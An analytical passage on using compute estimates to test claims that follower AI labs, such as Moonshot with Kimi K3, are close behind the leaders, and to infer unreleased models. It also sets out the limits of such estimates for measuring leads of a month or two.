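Compute estimates are most useful for testing claims that a follower has almost caught up. In July 2026, scaling01 put Moonshot's Kimi K3 between 1.2 and 4.4 months behind, depending on the index. If Moonshot had a tenth of the leaders' compute and effective compute was growing 15-fold a year, Moonshot would have had to get about 3.7 times as much out of each operation as the leaders did to be 4.4 months behind, and 7.6 times as much to be 1.2 months behind.

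The first figure fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold. The second is hard to believe for general ability, but plausible for a narrower set of skills, where distillation can save much more compute. The compute estimates therefore give some reason to trust the ECI estimate over the shorter one, and they don't depend on knowing when either side finished its models. They aren't proof, since R1 came close to o1 on some tests with perhaps a tenth of the compute.

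Compute can also suggest that a leader has a large unreleased model. If a developer has had a much bigger cluster for longer than a training run takes, and none of its products seems to have needed it, the developer may have an unreleased model. It may also have used the cluster for experiments, serving customers, or a large run with disappointing results. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted from OpenAI's plans for new data centres that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out about 11 months later. Even if the prediction about compute was right, it didn't show when during those months OpenAI first had a working model.

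Compute estimates are much too rough to correct a lead by a month or two. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, one month of progress is an increase of about 25%. Even an estimate with Epoch AI's highest-confidence label can be wrong by a factor of three, which is equivalent to almost five months of progress.
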